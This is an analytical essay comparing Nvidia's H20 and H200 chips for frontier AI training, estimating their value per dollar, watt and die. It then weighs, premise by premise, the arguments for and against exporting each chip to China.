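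Some work falls between the two kinds. In the earlier example of decode with 75 simultaneous users, one H200 matched 2.4 H20s. The formula can treat such work as a blend. If one H200 does the work of R H20s on a task, the task counts as (R − 1.2) ÷ 5.5 compute-bound, or 22% here.

### How much of frontier training is compute-bound

Practically all of pretraining counts towards s, but only part of reinforcement learning does, mainly the weight updates and the prefill in rollouts.

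Updates take between about a sixth and two fifths of the chip time in the cases described earlier. Counting only generation and training, updates took 30% of the time in Gao and colleagues' test on software tasks and 35% in Tan and colleagues' mathematics test, both run on H800s. The shares could rise to 38% and 43% on H200s, which decode faster but train no faster. Alibaba assigned one chip in six to updates when it trained its coding model.

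The rollouts vary more. The blending rule, applied to the earlier estimates for whole reinforcement learning jobs, gives a compute-bound share of 0.33 to 0.47 for Yan and colleagues' mathematics problems and almost 0.9 for FrozenLake, the game in which the model reads far more than it writes. Gao and colleagues report that the agent tasks in their production clusters fall into two groups, those with fewer than five turns and those with more than ten. A developer's average therefore depends on which group makes up most of its training, and few individual tasks are likely to fall in the middle.

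For the whole programme:

s = pretraining's share of the time + reinforcement learning's share × the compute-bound part of reinforcement learning

The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is the least certain input, and it differs between developers. The table shows results for three assumed splits. Each cell gives s, followed by the number of H20s per H200.

| Reinforcement learning's share of H200 time | Mostly decode (0.2 compute-bound) | Mathematics (0.4) | Agents that read a lot (0.9) |
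|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 → 6.3 | 0.94 → 6.4 | 0.99 → 6.6 |
| 50% | 0.60 → 4.5 | 0.70 → 5.1 | 0.95 → 6.4 |
| 90% | 0.28 → 2.7 | 0.46 → 3.7 | 0.91 → 6.2 |

If reinforcement learning takes at most half of the time, s is at least 0.6 regardless of the tasks, so 0.6 to 1 is a reasonable range for a programme with a large pretraining run of its own. For a developer that starts from a finished model and does only reinforcement learning, s could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

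With s between 0.6 and 1, one H200 does the work of 4.5 to 6.7 H20s on paper. Large pretraining runs probably need only 5.2 to 5.7 H20s per H200, because the H20 uses a larger share of its peak speed. If this is also true during the updates, the 4.5 to 6.7 range falls to 3.6 to 5.7. In the example programme, with its equal split and mathematics tasks, one H20 does about one eighty-thousandth of the work per year.

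Shifting training from pretraining to long mathematical reasoning raises the H20's value relative to the H200, but shifting it to agents that read many files and screenshots barely changes that relative value.

### Value per dollar

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia would charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, 2.35 times the $11,500 that IFP used for the H20. At these prices, $1 billion buys about 37,000 H200s or 87,000 H20s.

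| For $1 billion | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 37,000 | 87,000 |
| FP8 speed (quintillion operations per second) | 73 | 26 |
| Memory bandwidth (thousand TB/s) | 178 | 348 |
| Total memory (million GB) | 5.2 | 8.3 |

For the same money, the H200 provides 2.8 times as much computing speed as the H20 but half the bandwidth. The H200 is the better buy when it replaces more than 2.35 H20s. According to the formula, this happens when s is above 0.21. All the programmes in the previous table exceed that threshold, though the one with 90% decode-heavy reinforcement learning does so only narrowly.

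It isn't clear whether the $27,000 includes the 25% US tariff. SiliconANGLE reported the figure two weeks before the president signed the tariff, but three weeks after he announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue, so Nvidia could already have allowed for it. Importers can sometimes reclaim a duty when goods leave the country again, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that this tariff allows no such refund.

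If the price includes the tariff, and customs officials value the chip at its price before tax, Nvidia keeps $21,600 per chip and the comparison doesn't change. If Nvidia adds the tariff on top, the buyer pays $33,750. The H200's computing speed per dollar then falls to 2.3 times the H20's, and s has to exceed 0.32 for the H200 to be the better buy.

Prices also differ between customers by more than the tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the H200's online price in the US at $30,000 to $34,000, but says some buyers can get it for $17,000 to $19,000. Jiang and colleagues use about $35,000, the midpoint of the price range they found. For the H20, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes* cites Reuters' range of $10,000 to $12,000, which is close to IFP's figure.

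| H200 price (H20 at $11,500) | H200's computing speed per dollar, relative to the H20 | H20's bandwidth per dollar, relative to the H200 | The H200 is the better buy when s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 4.3 times | 1.3 times | 0.07 |
| $27,000 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times | 0.21 |
| $33,750 | 2.3 times | 2.4 times | 0.32 |
| $35,000 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 0.34 |

The H20 may cost more than $11,500 in China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Plans to Make H200 AI Chip an Appealing Option* cites Chinese media reports that eight H200s would cost about $200,000, similar to a comparable H20 system. At equal prices, the H20 would have no advantage left, since the H200 has 6.7 times the computing speed and 1.2 times the bandwidth.

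By late 2026, the official price was a poor guide to what a Chinese company without an import permit would pay. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. That is roughly $900,000, or over $110,000 for each chip and its share of the server. A company that could still find H20s at $11,500 would get more computing speed and bandwidth per dollar from them, but the same shortage has probably raised H20 prices too.

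Networking makes the H20 less attractive, because a cluster of H20s has more chips to connect. IFP's 2025 report assumes that networking costs the same per chip for every type of chip. Its figures imply that servers make up about 60% of an H200 cluster's cost, networking 29% and energy 10%. If H20 servers are cheaper by the same factor as the chips, then counting each chip's share of the cluster's costs, an H200 costs only about 1.6 times as much as an H20 and gives four times the computing speed per dollar. The H20's lead in bandwidth per dollar falls from 2.0 to 1.3 times. An owner could avoid most of this effect by giving the H20s a cheaper network. If networking cost a quarter as much per H20, an H200 would again cost about 2.5 times as much as an H20.

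### Value per watt, per die and per memory stack

The case for the H200 is stronger for a developer short of electricity than for one short of money. Based on the maximum power of the chips alone, the H200 does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H20, which outweighs the H20's higher bandwidth per watt when s is above 0.1.

Counting the power used by the rest of the server shifts the comparison further toward the H200. By the earlier server figures, an H200 and its share of the other parts draw up to 1,275 watts, while an H20 and its share draw 690 to 975 watts. The H200 therefore does 3.6 to 5.1 times as much arithmetic per watt, and the H20 has 1.1 to 1.5 times as much bandwidth per watt.

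For a chip maker, dies and memory stacks can be scarcer than money or power. IFP's 2026 report describes shortages of all three main inputs: advanced processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins them. The three big memory makers had sold all their 2026 output, and orders for packaging exceeded capacity until at least mid-year.

An H20 uses up as many of these parts as an H200, with one GH100 die and, very probably, six memory stacks.

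| | H200 | H20 | H200 divided by H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed per die (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 6.7 |
| Bandwidth per die (TB/s) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| FP8 speed per memory stack (trillion operations per second) | 330 | 49 | 6.7 |
| Bandwidth per memory stack (GB/s) | 800 | 667 | 1.2 |

By this measure the H200 is better for every kind of work, and its advantage over the H20 is the same as in the per-chip comparison. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026. Together they can perform about 495 quintillion FP8 operations per second, with a combined memory bandwidth of 1.2 million TB/s. If the same number of dies and memory stacks had been made into H20s, the totals would have been 74 quintillion operations per second and 1.0 million TB/s.

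An H20 could use fewer scarce parts than this count suggests, for two reasons. The 96 GB version has an older type of memory, so it doesn't use the HBM3e stacks that the H200 shares with newer chips. Nvidia may also be able to make H20s from dies too faulty for an H200, since most of an H20's arithmetic units are switched off. Using those dies wouldn't reduce the supply of H200s. The 141 GB version almost certainly has HBM3e, so only the second reason could apply to it.

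### What the buyer already owns

The formula assumes each type of chip must do every part of the programme. A developer with both types can give each the work it does best, so an additional chip can be worth more than the formula implies.

For example, a developer might have 100 H200s and a programme in which s is 0.5, so 50 of the H200s do compute-bound work and the other 50 generate rollouts. If the developer buys 120 H20s, which can generate as many rollouts as 100 H200s, all the original H200s can switch to compute-bound work. Both halves of the programme then run twice as fast, as if the developer had bought another 100 H200s.

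Each H20 in this fleet does the work of 0.83 of an H200, so the 120 H20s match 100 H200s. They cost about $1.4 million, compared with $2.7 million for the H200s. In a fleet of their own, the H20s would also have to do the compute-bound half of the programme, and all 120 would do the work of only 30 H200s, or 0.25 each.

The high value lasts only while there are rollouts left to take over. A 121st H20 would have to do its own share of the compute-bound work, so it would add 0.25 of an H200. The number of H20s that a fleet can absorb at the higher value is:

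H20s per H200 owned = 1.2 × (1 − s) ÷ s

That gives 4.8 for s = 0.2, 1.2 for s = 0.5 and 0.5 for s = 0.7. A developer that mostly does pretraining soon runs out of suitable work for H20s.

By the same reasoning, an H200 is worth more in a fleet of mostly H20s. The first H200 can spend all its time on compute-bound work, so it replaces 6.7 H20s, even if s is 0.5 and the formula gives 3.95.

Yan and colleagues' experiment shows a gap of about this size. Each H20 replaced two thirds of an H800 in a mixed group, but only about a fifth of one in a group of only H20s. The gap is this wide only when the rollouts suit the H20, as they did for the mathematics problems in this experiment.

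Chinese companies are closer to the second situation, with many H20s and few H200s. According to AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November 2026. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, while giving priority to Chinese processors for running models.

At s = 0.5, 10,000 H200s could keep 12,000 H20s busy with rollouts. A company with more H20s than that is short of computing speed, and would gain as much from one more H200 as from 6.7 more H20s. A rule that reserves H200s for training therefore directs them to the work where they add the most to an H20 fleet, though a company might prefer to use some for long prompts.

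### What the reported quantities amount to

A chip count means little without the chip type, so the table converts the main reported quantities into computing speed and bandwidth. The last column gives the number of H200s with the same training value at s = 0.5, treating each quantity as a separate fleet.

| Quantity | Chips | FP8 speed (quintillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | Value in H200s at s = 0.5 |
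|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s produced by the end of 2025 | 1.46 million | 432 | 5.8 | 370,000 |
| Hopper sales to China, quarter to October 25, 2026 | about 89,000 H200s | 176 | 0.43 | 89,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 1,187 | 2.9 | 600,000 |
| H200 exports that the January 2026 rule could allow | about 790,000 | 1,560 | 3.8 | 790,000 |

IFP adds SemiAnalysis' estimate of 1 million H20s made in 2024 to its own estimate of 460,000 for 2025, which it derived from Nvidia's sales of $5.25 billion. By IFP's count, H20s make up 29% of the world's Hopper chips but provide only 6% of their total computing speed. They provide between a quarter and a third of the memory bandwidth, depending on how many of the other chips are H200s. Measuring China's H20s by computing speed alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much text they can generate.

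AsiaOne reports that Colette Kress put sales of licensed Hopper data-centre products at $2.4 billion, but it doesn't give the number of chips. The table's figure of 89,000 assumes that all the sales were H200s at $27,000 each. At $33,750 each, the figure would be 71,000. Both estimates could be too high if the sales included complete servers or networking equipment. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

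In computing speed, 89,000 H200s equal about 594,000 H20s, which is more than Nvidia produced in all of 2025 by IFP's estimate. In bandwidth, they equal only 107,000. One quarter of modest H200 sales therefore added the equivalent of 41% of the combined computing speed of all the H20s ever made, but only 7% of their combined bandwidth.

AsiaOne attributes the figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to two people familiar with the matter. If companies installed them, these H200s would have 2.7 times the total computing speed of the 1.46 million H20s and half their total memory bandwidth. The H200s would be worth more for training whenever s is above 0.22. They could fill 18 clusters like the one in the earlier pretraining example, while the H20s could fill fewer than seven.

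Nvidia's reported sales are too low to account for that many chips. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, so they were below $1 billion. Together with the $2.4 billion, that would pay for at most about 125,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Either Nvidia hasn't yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. Enough H200s exist, since IFP puts Nvidia's stock at up to 950,000 in early 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million.

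IFP's 2026 report estimates that the January rule, which caps exports at half the volume shipped to US customers, allows exports of about 787,500 H200s, and at most a million. James reports that the US licences let each company buy up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The ten companies with US approval could therefore buy up to a million in total. A Chinese company can train just as well on an H200 in another country, so an estimate of training value should include chips that never reach the mainland.

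The table's last column counts the H20s and H200s as separate fleets, which understates their combined training value. At s = 0.5, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do compute-bound work full-time while 720,000 H20s generated rollouts for them and the other 740,000 H20s did both. The whole fleet would have the training value of about 1.39 million H200s, 43% more than the 970,000 from adding the two fleets' separate values. The real gain would be much smaller, because many companies own the H20s and use a large part of them to serve models.

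## Two arguments about exporting these chips, premise by premise

When the US government allowed sales of each chip to China, supporters argued that the chip would do little for frontier training. They called the H20 an inference chip, meaning one for running finished models, and the H200 an old-generation chip. The H20 is poor at pretraining, but the argument about it fails because developers now run models as part of training them. The argument about the H200 was weak in December 2025, when most of the largest known clusters still used chips from the same generation, Hopper. It becomes stronger as developers move to newer chips and learn to train in FP4.

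### The H20 as an inference chip

Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, reconstructs the strongest version of the first argument without fully endorsing it. It has three premises:

1. The H20 is poor at training, so a country that can import only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model.
2. Running models is separate from developing them, which makes the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development".
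3. The capacity to run models matters less than the capacity to train them. On this view, US controls should hold back China's frontier AI and leave its wider economy alone.

Leicht concedes that the line has blurred, since developers now improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer.

Nvidia and US officials rarely put the case this way in 2025. Officials mostly talked about how the H20 ranked against other chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" (Fox Business, *Nvidia's chips to China*), and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called it a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while defending the ban on the H20, had called it "very upper-end" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *US to Lift Export Curbs on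 Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the H20's memory bandwidth and told reporters in Beijing that it would be "excellent" for language models (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA CEO Praises China’s Open Source AI as ‘Catalyst for Global Progress’*).

These descriptions conflict because each fits only part of the specification. "Fourth-best" is about right for memory bandwidth, where the H20 came behind the B300, B200 and H200 but ahead of the H100. The H20 ranks far lower in arithmetic speed, at half that of the A100 from 2020.

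### Training on H20s

The first premise is true of a single chip, since a large pretraining run probably needs five or six H20s to replace each H200. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, cites a similar assessment from a July 2025 interview in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, that the Nvidia chip then available to China couldn't meet the training needs of models with a trillion weights. Wang and Delach call this chip the H200, but they must mean the H20, because the US didn't allow H200 sales to China until December.

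The premise is weaker when buyers order in bulk. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from April 2025, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, and calls this more than six times the size of Colossus, the US company xAI's cluster and the largest in the world at the time. That is true of the number of chips, but 1.3 million H20s have roughly the same total arithmetic speed as the 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus, and seven times the memory bandwidth. The order would therefore have given the three companies together about as much pretraining capacity as xAI had in one place, and far more capacity for producing text.

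IFP also reports that Tencent may have pretrained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. IFP calculates that this would have taken at least four months on about 2,700 chips, the most it thinks the US rule on supercomputers allows in a Chinese data centre. At an MFU of 40%, that many H20s perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in four months, a sixtieth of the frontier run in the earlier example. Like Ant Group's Ling-Plus, Hunyuan-Large is evidence that H20s can pretrain a good model, but not a frontier one.

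Leicht's premise also depends on the word "only". Chinese developers have H800s and Huawei chips, and some have probably used Blackwell chips too. They can pretrain on those and use H20s for other parts of the work.

### How running models contributes to training

The second premise is false for any developer that uses reinforcement learning, because rollouts are inference. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, made this point in March 2025 when it asked the US government to restrict the H20. In its submission, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic conceded that H20s are weaker than H100s "for initial training" but said that they "excel at text generation". Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with Chinese developers. The experiments with mathematics problems nevertheless support its claim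 about the hardware, but those with tasks that involve a lot of reading don't.

Synthetic data also links the two kinds of work. In *Ban the H20*, Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model generates high-quality examples, developers train a base model on them, and the improved base model becomes a better reasoning model that generates better examples. The H20 is fast enough to generate this data. At the best rate Ant Group measured for DeepSeek-R1, 714 tokens per second per chip, 10,000 H20s, not counting the chips that process the prompts, would generate a trillion tokens in about 39 hours. The same number of H200s would need about 13 hours at the rate vLLM's developers reported.

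H20s can also speed up training indirectly, by taking over other work from faster chips. If a company uses half of its 10,000 H200s to answer users' requests, 6,000 H20s could take over that work when it is mostly bandwidth-bound decode, though a model like DeepSeek-R1 would require about 15,000. The freed H200s would double the company's pretraining capacity. Leicht accepts that this effect exists, but objects that limiting China's total computing power would be a much broader policy than limiting frontier training.

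Critics of the sales made some claims that go beyond the evidence. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that H20s "directly enabled" DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), the committee had found that DeepSeek had access to roughly 30,000 H20s. Together, these chips have the arithmetic speed of about 4,500 H200s and the memory bandwidth of 25,000, so they would have suited R1's long reasoning better than V3's pretraining. But DeepSeek's access to H20s doesn't show which chips it used to produce R1's rollouts.

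The advocacy group ARI (2025) published a letter in which 20 former officials and policy experts call the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They add that it outperforms the H100 at inference, citing IFP, which put the lead at 20%. The H20 has that lead only during decode with few users.

Somala makes a related mistake in expecting memory to remain the limit for long texts even in models that use DeepSeek's MLA. If it did, that would favour older chips and the H20. But arithmetic speed limits the H20 in MLA's attention step at any text length, so the H20 falls further behind on these models as texts get longer.

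### The value of inference capacity

In reply to the third premise, Somala argues that the capacity to run models increasingly determines how fast they improve. Reasoning models do better when they can produce more tokens per question. Agents run for long periods and can learn from their own attempts. Automated researchers need chips for their own reasoning and for their experiments, so a developer with more of that capacity can pursue more ideas at once.

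This is persuasive about inference in general but less so about the H20. Agents and automated researchers read long files and experimental results, and the H20 is slow at processing input (prefill). The chip is best suited to reasoning models that write long answers to short questions.

China's existing computing infrastructure makes inference chips more useful there than they would otherwise be. Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher, An Lin, who observed that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are groups of disconnected chips in different places. These are nearly useless for one large pretraining run, but each group can serve users or generate rollouts on its own.

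Somala also argues that efficient software could more than offset a shortage of hardware. If China had a fifteenth of the US hardware but ran models 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as the US. The 30-fold figure comes from an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1. The calculation holds only if US developers don't adopt the same methods, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods.

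Leicht disagrees and considers current deployment "really not all that valuable", but this is a judgement about what today's models do for an economy. It doesn't support the conclusion that selling H20s leaves frontier training unaffected, because rollouts and synthetic data add to training whether or not ordinary users gain much from the models.

### The H200 as an old chip

The think tank ITIF makes the second argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It notes that Nvidia released the Hopper design in 2022, had since moved on to Blackwell and planned to release its next design, Rubin, in 2026. China would therefore get "good U.S. chips, but not America's best". Wang and Delach call the Trump administration's version of this reasoning "strategic obsolescence", a policy of selling powerful but outdated chips and withholding the newest ones.

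ITIF claims only that the sale wouldn't squander the main US advantage in AI, not that the H200 is useless for training. An argument that H200 sales add little to frontier training would have to show that frontier developers have moved on from Hopper, that newer chips are far better, and that using more of the older chips can't make up the difference.

### Which chips frontier developers use

When the US approved H200 exports, frontier developers had only begun to move from Hopper chips to Blackwell. IFP found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips, including the top seven. In June 2025, Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the Hopper chips provided over 70% of its computing speed. Developers had trained most of the recent frontier models on Hopper, and IFP knew of no published model trained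 on Blackwell.

A list of documented clusters lags behind what companies are installing. IFP estimated that by the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips would have nearly twice the total computing speed of the world's Hopper chips. It expected Hopper to remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026, because developers had used earlier generations for about four years. It also warned that this period could shorten, since Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year.

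By late 2026, the premise had become much more plausible. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said new export rules wouldn't hurt the company's revenue, citing the backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. Even Chinese developers seem to have moved to newer chips, as Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell. That claim is broader than the evidence from Unemployment Labs, which covers six models and doesn't prove that they trained on Blackwell.

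A developer that moves its largest pretraining runs to newer chips can still use its H200s, which remain fast enough for experiments, rollouts and serving users. "Moved on" therefore describes the developer's newest runs better than its whole stock of chips.

### What it costs to match a Blackwell cluster

IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than a cluster of B300s with the same FP8 speed. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion FP8 operations per second and an H200 server performs 16 quadrillion, so 2.25 H200 servers replace each B300 server. IFP splits the cost of the B300 cluster into 71% for servers, 19% for networking and 10% for energy. Its figures give the following costs, with the whole B300 cluster set to 100:

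| | B300 cluster | H200 cluster with the same FP8 speed | How the H200 figure arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 | 2.25 times as many, at $22.58 an hour each instead of $41.24 |
| Networking | 19 | 43 | 2.25 times as many chips to connect |
| Energy | 10 | 15 | 2.25 times as many, at 10.2 kW each instead of 15.1 kW |
| Total | 100 | 145 | |

The exact result is a 45% extra cost, which IFP rounds up. More than half of that extra cost is networking, and IFP assumes that connecting an H200 costs as much as connecting a B300. A buyer could save money with a slower network, since each H200 has less data to exchange.

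IFP also assumes that rental prices reflect purchase prices. The result depends on which chip the H200 is compared with. The older B200 has the same FP8 speed as the B300 in IFP's figures but rents for less, at $35.40 an hour per server. By the same method, an H200 cluster costs about 63% more than a B200 cluster.

An extra cost of 45–63% is a significant burden for a company, but it doesn't prevent frontier training. It is also much smaller than the gap between the two exported chips, since $1 billion buys 2.8 times as much computing speed in H200s as in H20s. IFP expects the Chinese government to pay part of the extra cost.

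### Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold advantage

Nvidia's marketing suggests a far larger gap. It credits the GB200, a system that joins Blackwell chips to Nvidia's own central processors, with 30 times the H200's performance at inference. IFP reduces this figure in three steps:

| Step | Divide by | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | | 30 |
| Run both chips in FP8, not the GB200 in FP4 | 2 | 15 |
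| Connect the H200s as tightly as the GB200s | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Compare equal spending, not equal numbers of chips | 2.5 | 1.7 |

In the middle step, Nvidia's test uses a large mixture-of-experts model that has to answer quickly, so many chips must share it and exchange data constantly. NVLink joins 72 chips in a GB200 system but only eight in an H200 server. In Nvidia's data, the H200's output drops abruptly from 24 to 17 tokens per second when a job grows past 8 chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 past 16 chips, and from 5.5 to 3 past 32 chips. Multiplying the three ratios gives 29%, so together the drops reduce output by a factor of 3.5.

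IFP removes this loss because Nvidia once advertised an NVLink system for 256 Hopper chips. But Nvidia no longer appears to sell that system, and IFP only speculates that Chinese engineers could rebuild one. With the loss included, the GB200's advantage for this workload is a factor of 6. Industry experts told IFP that a factor of 2.5 to 5 is typical for large mixture-of-experts models at commercial speeds.

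IFP finds a tie when answers are slow. In Nvidia's data, the GB200's advantage falls from 30 times to 5 times when each user receives only four tokens per second, and the adjustments for FP8 and price remove the rest. Few customers would accept service this slow. The case fits rollouts better, because a developer usually cares more about total tokens than about the speed of each attempt.

The adjustment for price looks too large. IFP divides by 2.5, but in its calculation for training clusters, a B200 server rents for only 1.57 times as much as an H200 server. IFP supports its final figure with another Nvidia test, in which the B200 was 4.3 times as fast as the H200 in FP8, without the large NVLink system. Dividing 4.3 by 1.57 instead of 2.5 raises the B200's price-adjusted advantage from 1.7 times to 2.7 times. The H200 is therefore probably further behind at inference than IFP concludes,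 though by far less than 30 times.

### FP4 training

IFP's cost estimate holds only if developers train in FP8 or a more precise format. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while neither the H200 nor the H20 can calculate in FP4.

As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading model that had been trained at this speed. OpenAI used 4-bit numbers for its open model GPT-OSS but mixed them with longer ones, so the chips still had to do the arithmetic in a slower format. Nvidia's researchers had trained a 12-billion-weight model in NVFP4, the company's own 4-bit format, with little loss of quality. Google and Anthropic had less reason to try, because they train largely on Google's and Amazon's chips, which don't support 4-bit training.

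A week after IFP's report, Nvidia announced that it was training the two larger Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4, so FP4 pretraining has moved beyond small tests. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to demonstrate it, and OpenAI, xAI and Meta seldom disclose which formats they use for their best models.

Developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in a more precise format. The table shows how the H200's cost changes with the share of the B300's arithmetic time that a developer moves from FP8 to FP4. It extends IFP's cost figures and leaves out time the chips spend waiting for data.

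| Share of arithmetic time moved to FP4 | Speedup of the B300 | H200s needed per B300 | Cost of an equal H200 cluster (B300 cluster = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Four fifths | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| All | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

In the last row, the H200 trails the B300 by almost exactly as much as the H20 trails the H200 in arithmetic speed. If FP4 training became practical, the H200 would therefore have roughly the same disadvantage that Nvidia designed into the H20, but the number of H20s needed to match an H200 wouldn't change.

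### Making up the difference with more chips

A developer can close the gap in FP8 by using more chips. Matching 100,000 B300s takes 225,000 H200s and about 1.5 times the power. Industry experts told IFP that pretraining generally doesn't need large NVLink systems, and that a penalty might appear only in clusters of well over 100,000 chips. If all the arithmetic moves to FP4, the developer needs 675,000 H200s and 4.6 times the power. That is more than the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. The premise is therefore false for FP8 training but could become true in practice for FP4.

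Better software can also make up for weaker chips. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on only 2,048 H800s. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency.

The most detailed case against the sales is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. McGuire supposes that Nvidia exports three million H200s to China in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided them equally, each would get 750,000 chips, with nearly three times the computing power McGuire attributes to Colossus. McGuire expects the companies to use the chips mainly for training, in a few large data centres, and notes that China has no shortage of electricity. The exports would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

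That scenario didn't happen. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the think tank IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 chips, 30% of the number in that scenario. Nvidia had stopped shipping by November. McGuire's reasoning about training still holds at smaller volumes, because 100,000 H200s in one place would be a large training cluster by 2025 standards.

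IFP makes a similar calculation for whole countries. Without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited exports of the older H200 would cut this ratio to between 1.3 and 4.0 if US developers compute in FP8, but only to between 2.1 and 6.7 if they make full use of FP4.

McGuire and other critics also reject the comparison with Blackwell and instead compare the H200 with the chip a Chinese developer would otherwise use. IFP calculates that the H200 has 32% more computing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C achieves only 60% of the H100's performance. Feith, a former US National Security Council official, says Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR still lags behind the H100. An old Nvidia chip can therefore be the best a Chinese company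 can legally own. The H200 adds less if the company can rent Blackwell chips abroad, so the US rule of November 2026 against such rentals makes the H200 more valuable to it.

### The debate in China

Chinese commentators argued about whether to buy the H200. Wang and Delach, who reviewed state media and commentary close to the government, found that the case for buying rested on computing power and training speed. Supporters argued that Chinese companies had ideas and engineers but that slow training held them back. The newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to training-heavy work.

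Buyers therefore wanted the H200 mainly for training, where it adds little according to the second argument. Chinese officials' reported guidance of July 2026 also reserved the H200 for training. This shows that the H200 was better for training than the Chinese alternatives, but not that it could compete with Blackwell. Some US executives expected other uses too. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reports that executives at leading US developers feared new competition outside China from companies like Alibaba.

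Wang and Delach found four objections to buying, and none of them concerned the H200's speed:

- *Dependence.* The US had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, after companies had built systems around it, and could do the same with the H200.
- *Crowding out.* Chinese chip makers need customers and experience. Beijing considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order.
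- *Security.* In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied.
- *Software.* Developers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, find it costly to switch to Huawei's equivalent later.

US officials unintentionally strengthened these objections. In July 2025, Lutnick said the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that such remarks spread on Chinese social media, where they sounded like an admission that the US allowed the H20 only because it was a downgraded chip that could hold Huawei back.

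### Where benchmarks stop helping

Some of these disputes are about hardware, and measurements can settle them. Engineers can test how many H20s match one H200 in rollouts, how much of a training run works in FP4, and how large an H200 cluster can grow before its chips spend too much time waiting for one another. A published test of H20s and H200s on the same reinforcement learning job would resolve most of the disagreement about the H20.

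Whether sales would slow China's own chip industry is also a factual question, but one about markets. Leicht argues that Chinese companies would keep using Nvidia's chips while they could, so Chinese chips and models would take longer to become closely matched. IFP replies that China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so imports would add to domestic production rather than replace it. Leicht also raises a problem for supporters of the sales, which is that every H20 used in China could free a Huawei chip for export.

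Events in 2026 haven't decided the matter. In an interview transcribed in *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek released V4, which runs on Huawei's chips, the same month. No licensed H200s had yet reached China, so supporters of exports can blame this on the lack of sales. Critics can point out that Beijing restricted H200 imports even after the US had approved them.

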